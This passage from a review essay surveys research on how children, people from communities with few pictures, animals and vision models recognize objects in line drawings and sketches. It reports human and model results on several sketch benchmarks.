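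They handed him, one at a time, 21 outline drawings and photographs of people and things he could name, including cars, shoes, dolls and keys. With one exception, he saw an outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't use the photograph to work out the drawing.

The researchers recorded his answers and played them to two judges who had not attended the test. The judges first listened to him naming the real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They then tried to work out from his answers what each card had shown, knowing only that there were eight possible names. Hochberg and Brooks counted the line drawings that both judges identified correctly and calculated that the probability of doing so well by chance was far below 1%.

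The boy then spent a month with picture books, still without anyone naming what was in them, and took a second test with new pictures. During that month he also played with a box made of stiff wire. He immediately called one drawing of it a "box", but he was unsure about another.

The experiment had only one participant, and he had seen some pictures. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, billboards lined the highways, and he had glimpsed a picture book or a baby-food label six times. The result therefore shows that he could recognize drawings without instruction, but not that he could have done so without any exposure to pictures. The calculation probably also overstates how certain the result is. Many cards came in runs of two or three showing the same object, so a child who repeated a word could be right several times in a row.

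Still, nobody had connected a picture with an object for him. If drawings were arbitrary symbols, he could not have learned from billboards what they meant. In 1977, Jahoda and colleagues reported a replication with children who had grown up with few pictures.

### Objects and depth in communities with few pictures

Early reports from Africa contradict each other. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, quotes a Scottish missionary who wrote in the late 19th century that people couldn't see the ox and the dog in a black-and-white picture until he pointed out the horn and the tail. In another report, some of the audience fled from a projected picture of an elephant, and the chief looked behind the screen to see whether the animal had a body.

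More systematic studies mostly found that people recognized familiar things in pictures. Kennedy (1974), in *A Psychology of Picture Perception*, describes a 1937 study of two neighboring peoples in Nigeria, the Yoruba, who made many images, and the Nupe, whose art was purely decorative. Both had little difficulty identifying people and animals in photographs, and no trouble recognizing a bush fire even in a dark, indistinct one.

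Line drawings are a harder test than photographs because they leave out much more. Kennedy and Ross (1975) studied how the Songe of Papua New Guinea understood outline drawings. *Young Children's Use of Surface and Object Information in Drawings* (Dillon and Spelke, 2016) cites their study among the evidence that drawings of the edges of surfaces and objects are easy to interpret.

But not every group found recognition easy. Bovet and Vauclair (2000), in *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, describe a study by Deregowski and colleagues in a remote part of Ethiopia. The participants recognized the drawings only gradually and with considerable effort, and they seemed to find the task stressful. Some experience with pictures evidently helps, even if people don't need to learn a code to understand them.

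Recognizing an object in a drawing is a different skill from seeing how far away it is meant to be. The psychologist William Hudson studied how people in South Africa perceived depth in drawings of a hunter, an antelope and an elephant. The elephant is small because it is supposed to be far away, and in some versions overlapping hills or the converging edges of a road also indicate distance. Hudson asked what the man was doing and which animal was closer to him. Many African children and adults answered as if all the figures were at the same distance, with the hunter aiming at the elephant. However, people in all of his groups identified the man and the animals fairly consistently.

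Kennedy criticizes Hudson's depth test. The drawings were sketchy, and some participants told Hudson that they were ambiguous. Others relied on reasoning instead of the depth cues, arguing that nobody would attack an elephant with a spear. The setting may also have made people anxious, since a white researcher was questioning Black laborers in South Africa. Some took as long as an hour to answer.

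Deregowski tried to avoid some of these problems by asking people in Zambia to build, with sticks and clay, what they saw in a drawing of two connected squares. Many who had failed to see depth in Hudson's drawings built three-dimensional models. Deregowski concluded that a person who misses the depth in Hudson's drawings won't necessarily miss it in other pictures (reported in Cole and Scribner, *Culture and Thought*, 1974).

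How people interpreted the questions only partly explains the difficulty. In another experiment, participants viewed one of Hudson's drawings with one eye and a movable spot of light with both. They had to place the light at the same distance as each figure. People who saw depth in the drawing moved the light farther back for the elephant than for the hunter. A group of African workers, most of whom had shown no sign of seeing depth in the other tests, put it at the same distance for both.

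People can learn to use depth cues fairly quickly. Cole and Scribner describe a study of 24 mine apprentices from the Temne people of West Africa, all of whom had given "flat" answers. Some of them received eight hours of lessons in drawing with depth cues. Three months later they did better than the others, including on pictures they hadn't seen before.

### Infants and the idea that a picture stands for something

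Researchers can test whether infants recognize pictures by measuring how long they look at them. Infants lose interest in things they have seen before, so if they get used to a live face and then ignore a photograph of it, they have probably noticed the similarity. Bovet and Vauclair describe five-month-olds who did this with no experience of photographs. But the infants regained interest when shown a stranger's photograph only if the stranger differed from the first person in sex, hair color and hairstyle. They seemed to be matching rough features rather than recognizing the individual.

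Infants can also recognize line drawings. Long, Fan and colleagues, in *Parallel developmental changes in children's drawing and recognition of visual concepts*, cite a 1979 study in which five-month-olds matched line drawings of faces with photographs. In another study, which Bovet and Vauclair review, 12-month-olds could recognize an object in an outline drawing or a colored silhouette after looking at the real object for 30 seconds, but not after only 15. Newborns whose average age was less than three days could tell objects from photographs of them but gave no sign of noticing the similarity.

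Understanding that a picture stands for something else takes longer. Nine-month-olds try to grasp the objects in photographs, although they can tell a photograph from a real object. In one study, researchers used photographs to show children where a toy was hidden. The 30-month-olds found it, but the 24-month-olds didn't use the information. Even younger children can recognize objects in photographs, so the 24-month-olds probably had difficulty treating the picture as information about a real room.

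Even at four, children use pictures in a limited way. Dillon and Spelke showed 144 four-year-olds line drawings of a room and asked them to put a stuffed animal in the marked place. The children could use either the walls or the furniture as a guide, but they didn't combine the two. Rendition benchmarks don't test this kind of understanding or depth perception, because a model only has to name the object.

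### Chimpanzees, monkeys and pigeons

If the ability to recognize drawings comes with ordinary vision, some other animals should have it too. Many do react to pictures. A tame marmoset grabbed at photographs of insects and showed fear of a picture of a cobra. But Bovet and Vauclair warn that such reactions often mean the animal has mistaken the picture for the real thing or responded to a single feature. A male robin, for example, will react to a tuft of red feathers as if it were another robin.

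Close and Call (2014), in *From colour photographs to black-and-white line drawings*, used a stricter test. They taught four chimpanzees to touch photographs of trees rather than flowers for food, then showed them less realistic pictures. One adolescent, Alex, chose correctly at least 80% of the time even with shaded, sketch-like black-and-white images that software had made from photographs. But none of the four chimpanzees could apply what they had learned to plain line drawings.

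The chimpanzees may have learned to choose trees by the texture of the leaves, which a line drawing lacks, so this doesn't prove that they can't recognize a drawn tree. Chimpanzees did better in two earlier studies. In one, a chimpanzee called Ai recognized line drawings of individual people and apes she knew. In the other, two of three young chimpanzees applied a category they had learned from photographs to line drawings, though none of the adults did so at first. These results are too mixed to support the general claim in *Where to draw the line?* (2021) that chimpanzees understand line drawings without training.

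In a 1976 experiment, pigeons treated photographs and silhouettes as equivalent to solid objects, but did not do the same with line drawings. VGG-19, a network trained on photographs, also did much better with silhouettes than with outlines. Other researchers have since argued that pigeons perceive line drawings much as people do, so the similarity between pigeons and the network may not hold in general.

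### Why lines might work at all

Adults identify objects in line drawings nearly as quickly and accurately as in photographs, according to a 1988 study by Biederman and Ju that Hertzmann cites. *Where to draw the line?* reports the same for whole scenes. Adults therefore probably don't decode a drawing slowly, piece by piece. The skill could still be learned, though, because adults also read printed words very quickly after years of practice.

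One explanation, proposed by Sayim and Cavanagh in 2011, is that lines trigger the brain's responses to edges. In a photograph, an object's boundary often appears as an abrupt change from light to dark, and cells in the brain's early visual areas respond to such changes. A thin black line on white paper has a change on each side, so it could activate the same cells. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* (2023) mentions brain studies that fit this idea, in which drawings engaged the same regions as photographs.

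Hertzmann considers this explanation incomplete. The edges in a photograph differ from the lines an artist would draw. Shadows, for example, produce edges that many drawings leave out. An image made of edges is also no more natural than a drawing, so the theory doesn't explain why people see an object in it. And white lines on black can suggest different lighting from black lines on white, even though the edges are in the same places.

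Hertzmann's own proposal, the realism hypothesis, is that people see a line drawing as if it were a realistic image of an object under particular lighting. It is possible to construct such an image step by step:

1. Imagine that every surface in the scene is matte white.
2. Remove all the lights except one at the viewer's position, like a headlight.
3. Calculate the brightness of each visible point.
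4. Draw black lines along the narrow dark valleys in the resulting image.

The brightness at a point **p** is

I = **n** · (**c** − **p**) / ‖**c** − **p**‖,

where **c** is the viewer's position and **n** is an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface. Brightness is 1 where the surface faces the viewer and falls to 0 where it turns edge-on.

For a round lighthouse tower seen from far away at the same height, this simplifies to I = √(1 − x²), where x is 0 at the middle of the tower and 1 at either side. The brightness is still 0.87 halfway to the side and 0.44 nine tenths of the way, then drops quickly to 0. The tower therefore looks mostly pale with a narrow dark band down each side, roughly what an artist draws with two black lines on white paper.

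People rarely see a white object lit only from where they are standing. Hertzmann argues that they don't need to have seen one, because they are familiar with white objects and with single light sources, such as a full moon, and vision copes well with new combinations. In a 2008 study, algorithms of this kind predicted most of the lines in artists' drawings of three-dimensional models. This shows that line drawings can resemble such images, but not that the brain interprets them that way.

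Drawings of boxes are a problem for the theory because people usually draw lines along the edges, while a real white cube doesn't have thin dark lines there under this lighting. Hertzmann suggests that viewers may see the lines as rounded corners, grooves or marks on the surface, or may have to learn what the inner lines mean. The studies of people without training in pictures don't seem to have included drawings that would test this.

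In *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, Hertzmann (2021) acknowledges that edges are often the best guide to where people draw lines, but argues that the realism hypothesis can also explain this. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart by looking at finished drawings.

The realism hypothesis also holds that the ability to understand drawings follows from the ability to understand real images. As informal evidence, Hertzmann ran several line drawings through a program that estimates distances in a scene. The program had trained only on photographs and film, but it gave plausible results for some drawings, especially street scenes, and poor results for others. VGG-19's trouble with outlines suggests that success with photographs isn't enough for understanding drawings. Children also learn from solid objects that they can handle and see from many sides, which may make a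 difference.

### What improves during childhood

Children continue to get better at making and recognizing drawings. Long and colleagues used a museum kiosk to collect 37,770 drawings of 48 kinds of object from 8,084 children aged 2 to 10. To measure how recognizable the drawings were, they trained a classifier on VGG-19's internal responses to some of the drawings and tested it on others. The older the children were, the more often the classifier identified their drawings correctly.

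Better hand control explains only part of this. Children who were good at tracing shapes made more recognizable drawings, but older children's drawings were still more recognizable after the researchers accounted for tracing skill. Even among drawings that the classifier recognized, those by older children had more of the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Practice drawing a particular object didn't seem to matter much, since drawings of the things that parents said children often drew were no more recognizable than the others.

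Other children at the kiosk guessed what some of the drawings showed, and older children made better use of the drawings' distinguishing features. The researchers conclude that children gradually learn what makes a rabbit look different from a dog, for example, and how to connect that knowledge with pictures. Infants can match a clear drawing of a face with a photograph, but children's ability to recognize rough sketches of similar animals continues to improve for years.

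Two-tone images are much harder for young children than for adults. Yoon, Winawer and colleagues (2007), in *Striking Deficiency in Top-Down Perceptual Reorganization of Two-Tone Images in Preschool Children*, made them by turning every part of a gray photograph either black or white. University students recognized 66% of the images without help, while groups of children aged about three to five recognized 16% to 19%.

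Adults and children differed more when the experimenter put the original photograph beside the two-tone image. Adults then saw the hidden figure immediately. Many children also claimed to see it, so the researchers asked them to mark features such as the nose in both pictures. One four-year-old marked a polar bear's nose and claws correctly in the photograph but in the wrong places in the two-tone version.

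| Pictures shown side by side | Group | Average score (1 = all parts match) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and two-tone image | Children | 0.33 |
| Photograph and two-tone image | Adults | 0.95 |
| Two identical photographs | Children | 0.94 |

The children scored high with identical photographs, which shows that they understood the task and could draw well enough to do it. Showing them the photograph before the two-tone image didn't help.

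The children may have lacked experience, or their brains may have been too immature to connect the scattered patches. Yoon and colleagues also suggest that children might have trouble using one picture as a guide to another, or that drawing might disrupt a fragile impression of the figure. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Two-tone images also leave the viewer to separate the object from its shadows, which the artist has already done in a typical outline drawing. They keep the lighting of the original photograph, so a black patch can be a shadow, dark fur or part of the background, and its border often doesn't follow the edge of the object.

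### Which pictures need learning?

People seem to need at most a little exposure to recognize photographs and clear outline drawings of familiar objects. Hertzmann allows that people may have to learn to understand line drawings of any kind, but suggests that they could learn very quickly because the skill overlaps so much with ordinary vision. Highly stylized pictures and children's drawings may take more learning.

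Understanding some techniques depends on experience. Foreshortening, for example, shows that part of a body points towards or away from the viewer. Hudson found that African children who couldn't read saw a man climbing stairs as having one leg shorter than the other, while European children who could read understood the picture.

Other styles use symbols that mean little to people who haven't learned them. Deregowski gives the example of a bear by Tsimshian artists of the Pacific coast of Canada, who drew the animal as if it had been split and spread flat, and included symbols for its particular characteristics. The attributes of Christian saints, such as Mary Magdalene's jar, are similar conventions.

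The style of picture people prefer may not be the one they understand most easily. In one study Deregowski describes, Zambian workers preferred a split drawing of a wire model to a perspective drawing, but they were better at picking out the actual model from the perspective drawing. This is hard to explain if pictures are purely conventional, because the more familiar or better-liked convention should then be easier to read.

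These studies mostly used photographs and line drawings. They didn't test whether people who had grown up without pictures could recognize objects in cartoons, embroidery or most of the other media in ImageNet-R, so how much learning those media require is largely unknown.

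## Do models read abstract drawings the way people do?

Models read abstract drawings only partly the way people do. Some models trained on very large image collections misread many of the same sketches as people, but most networks trained on ImageNet make different mistakes. Vision-language models can also answer some questions about a sketch from general knowledge of the object alone. Most of the models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest ones available now.

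### How to compare mistakes

A person and a model can each name 80 of 100 drawings correctly and still make very different mistakes. The person might miss the sparsest drawings, while the model misses the ones with thick lines. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compared people and networks by error consistency, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would predict.

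If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should still agree on a share of the images equal to

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the example, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The result depends on how many of the 20 mistakes the person and the model share:

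| Both wrong | Both right | Total agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 |
| 8 | 68 | 76 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | −0.25 |

Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answers the observers give. If a person calls a sketched dog a horse and a model calls it a teapot, they count as agreeing. Two observers can also make the same mistakes for different reasons, so high error consistency doesn't prove they recognize objects the same way.

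Small samples make the measure noisy. With 160 images, two unrelated observers who are each right 80% of the time would usually score between −0.15 and 0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives a method for calculating confidence intervals and planning experiments large enough to be conclusive.

### Edge maps and silhouettes

The 2020 study used the images from the original cue-conflict experiment and the answers of the ten people who had seen them. It compared these people with 16 ImageNet-trained networks from the AlexNet, VGG, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, Inception and ResNet families. It also included CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system.

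The networks' mistakes were more alike than people's were. On the cue-conflict images, where the right answer was the shape, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. CORnet-S scored 0.71 with ResNet-50 but only 0.07 with people, no better than ResNet-50 did with people. On the edge maps, too, networks and people agreed little more than they would by chance. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

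This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. If a person gets 87 of 100 images right and a network gets 14, they must disagree on at least 73. The last column of the table shows the highest error consistency ResNet-50 could have had with people, calculated from their accuracies.

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
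|---|---|---|---|
| Edge maps | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Cue-conflict images | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

On the edge maps, ResNet-50 could hardly have scored above zero, even if it had recognized only images that people found easy. Its low score therefore adds almost no information beyond the gap in accuracy. Silhouettes allow a better comparison. On these, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also made more human-like errors, although ImageNet accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation.

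### People and 52 models on ImageNet-Sketch

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, with 90 people, 52 models and 17 kinds of altered or unusual image. For the sketches, seven people each classified 800 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. As in the cue-conflict test, they saw each image briefly and chose from 16 broad categories. Five people did the same with repainted photographs. The results for edge maps and silhouettes came from the earlier group of ten.

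Almost half of the models were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others included vision transformers, adversarially trained networks and networks trained without class labels, such as SimCLR. Four types of model had trained on much larger collections: BiT-M (14 million images), Noisy Student (300 million), CLIP (400 million) and SWSL (940 million).

The best models beat people on the repainted photographs, but people were still more accurate on the sketches, silhouettes and edge maps. Across all 17 kinds of image, the most accurate model did not make the most human-like errors:

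| Model | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| SWSL, larger version | 69.8% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.21 |

Most of the models made very similar mistakes on the sketches, regardless of design. CLIP and SWSL were exceptions. Their errors were nearly as consistent with people's errors as one person's were with another's.

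The models' mistakes seem to depend more on their training images than on their design. On the sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with a small vision transformer, both of which had also trained on ImageNet. It scored only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 that had trained on repainted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

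This may also explain why CLIP and SWSL were closer to people. Both trained on images from the internet, which probably included many drawings, so their human-like errors on sketches aren't good evidence of abstraction. The number of training images can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student trained on about as many as CLIP, yet its errors were much less human-like overall.

On sketches, silhouettes and edge maps, the more accurate models almost always had higher error consistency with people. This is partly because a model can score higher on this measure when its accuracy is closer to people's. But on repainted photographs, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

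#### Human accuracy on the full benchmarks

The experiment with seven people is only a partial human baseline for ImageNet-Sketch. Its 16 categories cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a person who recognized a drawing as a dog didn't have to name the breed. People also saw each sketch for a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. Their accuracy therefore can't be compared with the 77% that the largest SigLIP 2 scores on the full benchmark.

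None of the studies in this section tested people on ImageNet-R. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues noted that most tests of this kind had no human data, and warned that researchers can't assume people would get almost everything right. Without human data, a model's score of 96% on ImageNet-R shows that it usually gives the intended label, but not whether it does better or worse than people.

### What changes inside a photo-trained network

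Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, looked for the point at which a photo-trained network starts to process drawings differently from photographs. A professional artist drew 42 objects in two ways. The "drawings" kept the contours from a photograph of each object but left out color and texture. The "sketches" had less detail and distorted some contours and features.

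In an online experiment, 480 people typed a one-word name for each picture they saw. Each person saw only photographs, only drawings or only sketches, so nobody could use a photograph to work out a drawing. People did almost equally well on photographs and drawings and slightly worse on sketches. VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, recognized 79% of the 42 objects in photographs, 14% in drawings and 2% in sketches.

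The researchers then measured how much VGG-16's internal responses differed between every pair of objects in each medium. If a photographed dog and a photographed cat produced similar responses, for instance, they checked whether a drawn dog and a drawn cat did too. The pattern of similarities was much the same for photographs, drawings and sketches in the early and middle layers, but it diverged in the late layers, which lead directly to the network's answer.

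Singer and colleagues conclude that networks trained on photos develop features that also work for drawings, but that biases in the later layers prevent the networks from using them. To test this, they retrained only the later layers on about 51,000 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. VGG-16 then did equally well on photographs and drawings, so its unchanged earlier layers must have kept enough information to recognize the drawings. But it still did badly on the sketches, even after training on so many line drawings.

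A version of VGG-16 trained on repainted photographs also did better than the original VGG-16 on the drawings, but not on the sketches. Texture bias therefore seems to explain some of the trouble with accurate drawings, but not the trouble with distorted ones.

The similarity in the early layers may not be evidence of abstraction, because the drawings had nearly the same contours as the photographs and similar responses could reflect lines in similar places. The comparison also doesn't show that a drawn dog and a photographed dog produced similar responses. The responses to drawings could all have been far from the responses to photographs, even if the distances within each set were the same. A final layer fitted to photographs would then fail on drawings, and retraining could fix it.

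*The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* found that information about an object's category emerges in people's brains about as quickly for drawings as for color photographs. One brain area involved in recognizing objects responded faster to photographs, but the study found no sign that drawings need an additional stage of processing.

### Sketches made in 4 to 32 seconds

People drew the SEVA sketches under different time limits, so the collection shows how recognition changes as detail disappears. Researchers asked 1,709 people to name sketches from a sample of 8,192, and at least 12 people named each one. Participants chose from 1,854 labels and could give up to five guesses per sketch.

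Mukherjee and colleagues combined all the answers for the sketches of one kind of object drawn under one time limit, such as lions drawn in 4 seconds. They then measured the spread of the answers by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers that a label received. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same label, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly over more labels. The researchers also scored how closely the wrong answers were related to the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 means that related labels were no more common than unrelated ones.

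| Time limit | People's answers that were correct | Entropy of people's answers | Relatedness of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

These percentages are far below people's 73% on TU-Berlin, partly because every guess counted. Someone who guessed "dog" and then correctly guessed "lion" was scored as half right. People also chose from more than seven times as many labels as in TU-Berlin.

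The 17 vision models included VGG-19, ResNet-50, CORnet-S, DINO, Noisy Student, SWSL and CLIP, and 12 were trained only on ImageNet. Like people, the models were less accurate on sparser sketches, but the range of their answers widened much less. Each halving of the drawing time raised the entropy of answers by about 0.13 for people and 0.03 for the models.

The difference in entropy may come partly from the experiment's design. The models answered through classifiers trained on sketches of the 128 objects, so they could give only those 128 labels, while people could also use the other 1,726.

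Mukherjee and colleagues therefore checked whether people and models found the same groups of sketches difficult or ambiguous, instead of comparing their scores directly. All the models agreed somewhat with people, and those that better predicted which sketches people would recognize also tended to better predict which ones people would disagree about. CLIP was among the most accurate models and among the closest to people. But no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

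The researchers also tested CLIPasso, a program that uses CLIP to turn a photograph into a sketch with a set number of strokes. People recognized its sketches about as often as hand-drawn ones. They also gave its detailed sketches names similar to those they gave hand-drawn sketches of the same objects, but they gave its sparsest sketches different names. This suggests that CLIP and people keep different features when they can keep only a few. However, the sparsest CLIPasso sketches were limited to four strokes, while the hand-drawn ones were limited to four seconds, so the two kinds of sketch may have differed for other reasons.

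### Newer networks on geometric drawings

*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compares people with a set of networks that includes newer ones, such as DINOv3. It starts with simple four-sided shapes. People looked for the odd one out, and the researchers treated two shapes as similar if people found them hard to tell apart. The best networks' similarities correlated with people's at almost 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model based on explicit properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

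The networks did less well on pictures, where they still fell short of people. The pictures showed 24 people, objects and other subjects, each as a color photograph, a line drawing and a composition of geometric shapes, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle.

In all the experiments, the size of a network's training set predicted its similarity to people better than its design or number of parameters. Pajot and colleagues attribute this to scale. But their smallest training set was ImageNet and their largest was a collection of two billion web images, so the larger sets may have helped by supplying more drawings and diagrams.

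### Can vision-language models identify the parts?

A model could name a sketched zebra from its stripes alone and miss everything else in the drawing. CommonSketch, from March 2026, tests for this with questions about parts. GPT-4o suggested parts for each kind of object. People then removed unsuitable suggestions and marked which parts appeared in each sketch.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o and eight open models. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and is approximate.

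| Model | Accuracy | Drawn parts it found | Missing parts it said were there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 83% | 10% |
| Molmo 7B | 81.2% | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.2% | 78% | 16% |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.9% | 89% | 39% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 73.9% | 69% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.6% | 82% | 50% |
| BLIP | 66.6% | 76% | 51% |
| PaliGemma2 3B | 62.4% | 81% | 71% |
| SmolVLM 500M | 52.6% | 35% | 15% |

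The accuracies overstate how well the models recognized parts, because about 64% of the parts they were asked about were in the drawings. A program that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than PaliGemma2 and SmolVLM and nearly as accurate as BLIP. Molmo found almost every part that was there but also reported many that weren't, as one would expect if it often relied on what such objects usually look like.

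GPT-4o was much better at saying when a part was missing, so it must have used the drawings. But the comparison favors it, because it suggested the list of parts and helped select the sketches.

Detail also affects how confidently a model names a sketch. Park and colleagues ran a zero-shot classifier on SEVA's sketches of six kinds of object. It gave the right name an average probability of 17% for 4-second sketches and 75% for 32-second ones.

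### Knowing how people draw without using the drawing

Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, show why a model's correct answer about a sketch may depend little on the sketch itself. They gave models a finished drawing, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order a person had drawn them. People usually agree on the order for a coffee cup, but not for an angel or a pig.

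The study covered nine models. Three were the smallest versions of commercial models: GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The others were InternVL2-8B, Molmo-7B-D and two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Most came fairly close to people's usual order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but the smaller LLaVA-1.5 did no better than a random order. Eight of the nine agreed with people more closely on objects that people draw in a consistent order.

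The researchers then tested whether the drawing had contributed anything, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the smaller LLaVA. They kept the text the same but replaced the sketch with a blank canvas, removed it, or showed a sketch of something else. The scores below measure how well the models' order for each pair of parts matched the human order.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sketch | 0.79 | 0.46 |
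| Blank canvas | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| No image | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Neither model did better with the correct sketch under any condition. Utintu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of drawing order comes from the language model, the component that processes text, and not from the image. They also gave Qwen a sketch and two possible drawing orders, one from that sketch and one from another, and it chose the right one no more often than chance.

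The result for Qwen is convincing, but LLaVA's result adds little because the model couldn't do the task even with the sketch. The researchers didn't run these controls on the other seven models. A finished drawing contains few clues to the order of its strokes, so people might not do much better on the two-choice test. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen didn't need the drawing to answer this question, but it doesn't show that Qwen can't use drawings.

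Naming an unlabeled sketch is a better test of vision because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A model that names sketches correctly far more often than chance must get some information from them, but a correct name doesn't show how much of the drawing it used. A model that recognizes a cup by its handle can mention the opening and the body from general knowledge, whether or not it detected them. A correct label with a plausible description is weak evidence that a model has worked out how the lines fit together. Stronger evidence would be an answer that changes correctly when someone removes or moves a part.

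Locating a part depends more directly on the image. In a pilot study, Utintu and colleagues asked a model about parts of objects in photographs, gray versions of those photographs, and sketches with three levels of detail. They examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to its answer. As the pictures became sparser, the attention stayed almost as concentrated but fell on the right part less often.

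A larger test of five open models found that some of this ability remains with sketches. LLaVA-1.5-13B's attention peaked on the correct part 46% of the time. When asked whether a part was on the left or the right, the model was correct 70% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 59%, so the model evidently used the drawing, but not very reliably.

The researchers also asked the model where to find parts that weren't in the drawings. It never pointed out that a part was missing. For example, when asked about the bell of an airplane, it answered that the bell was at the top of the wing.
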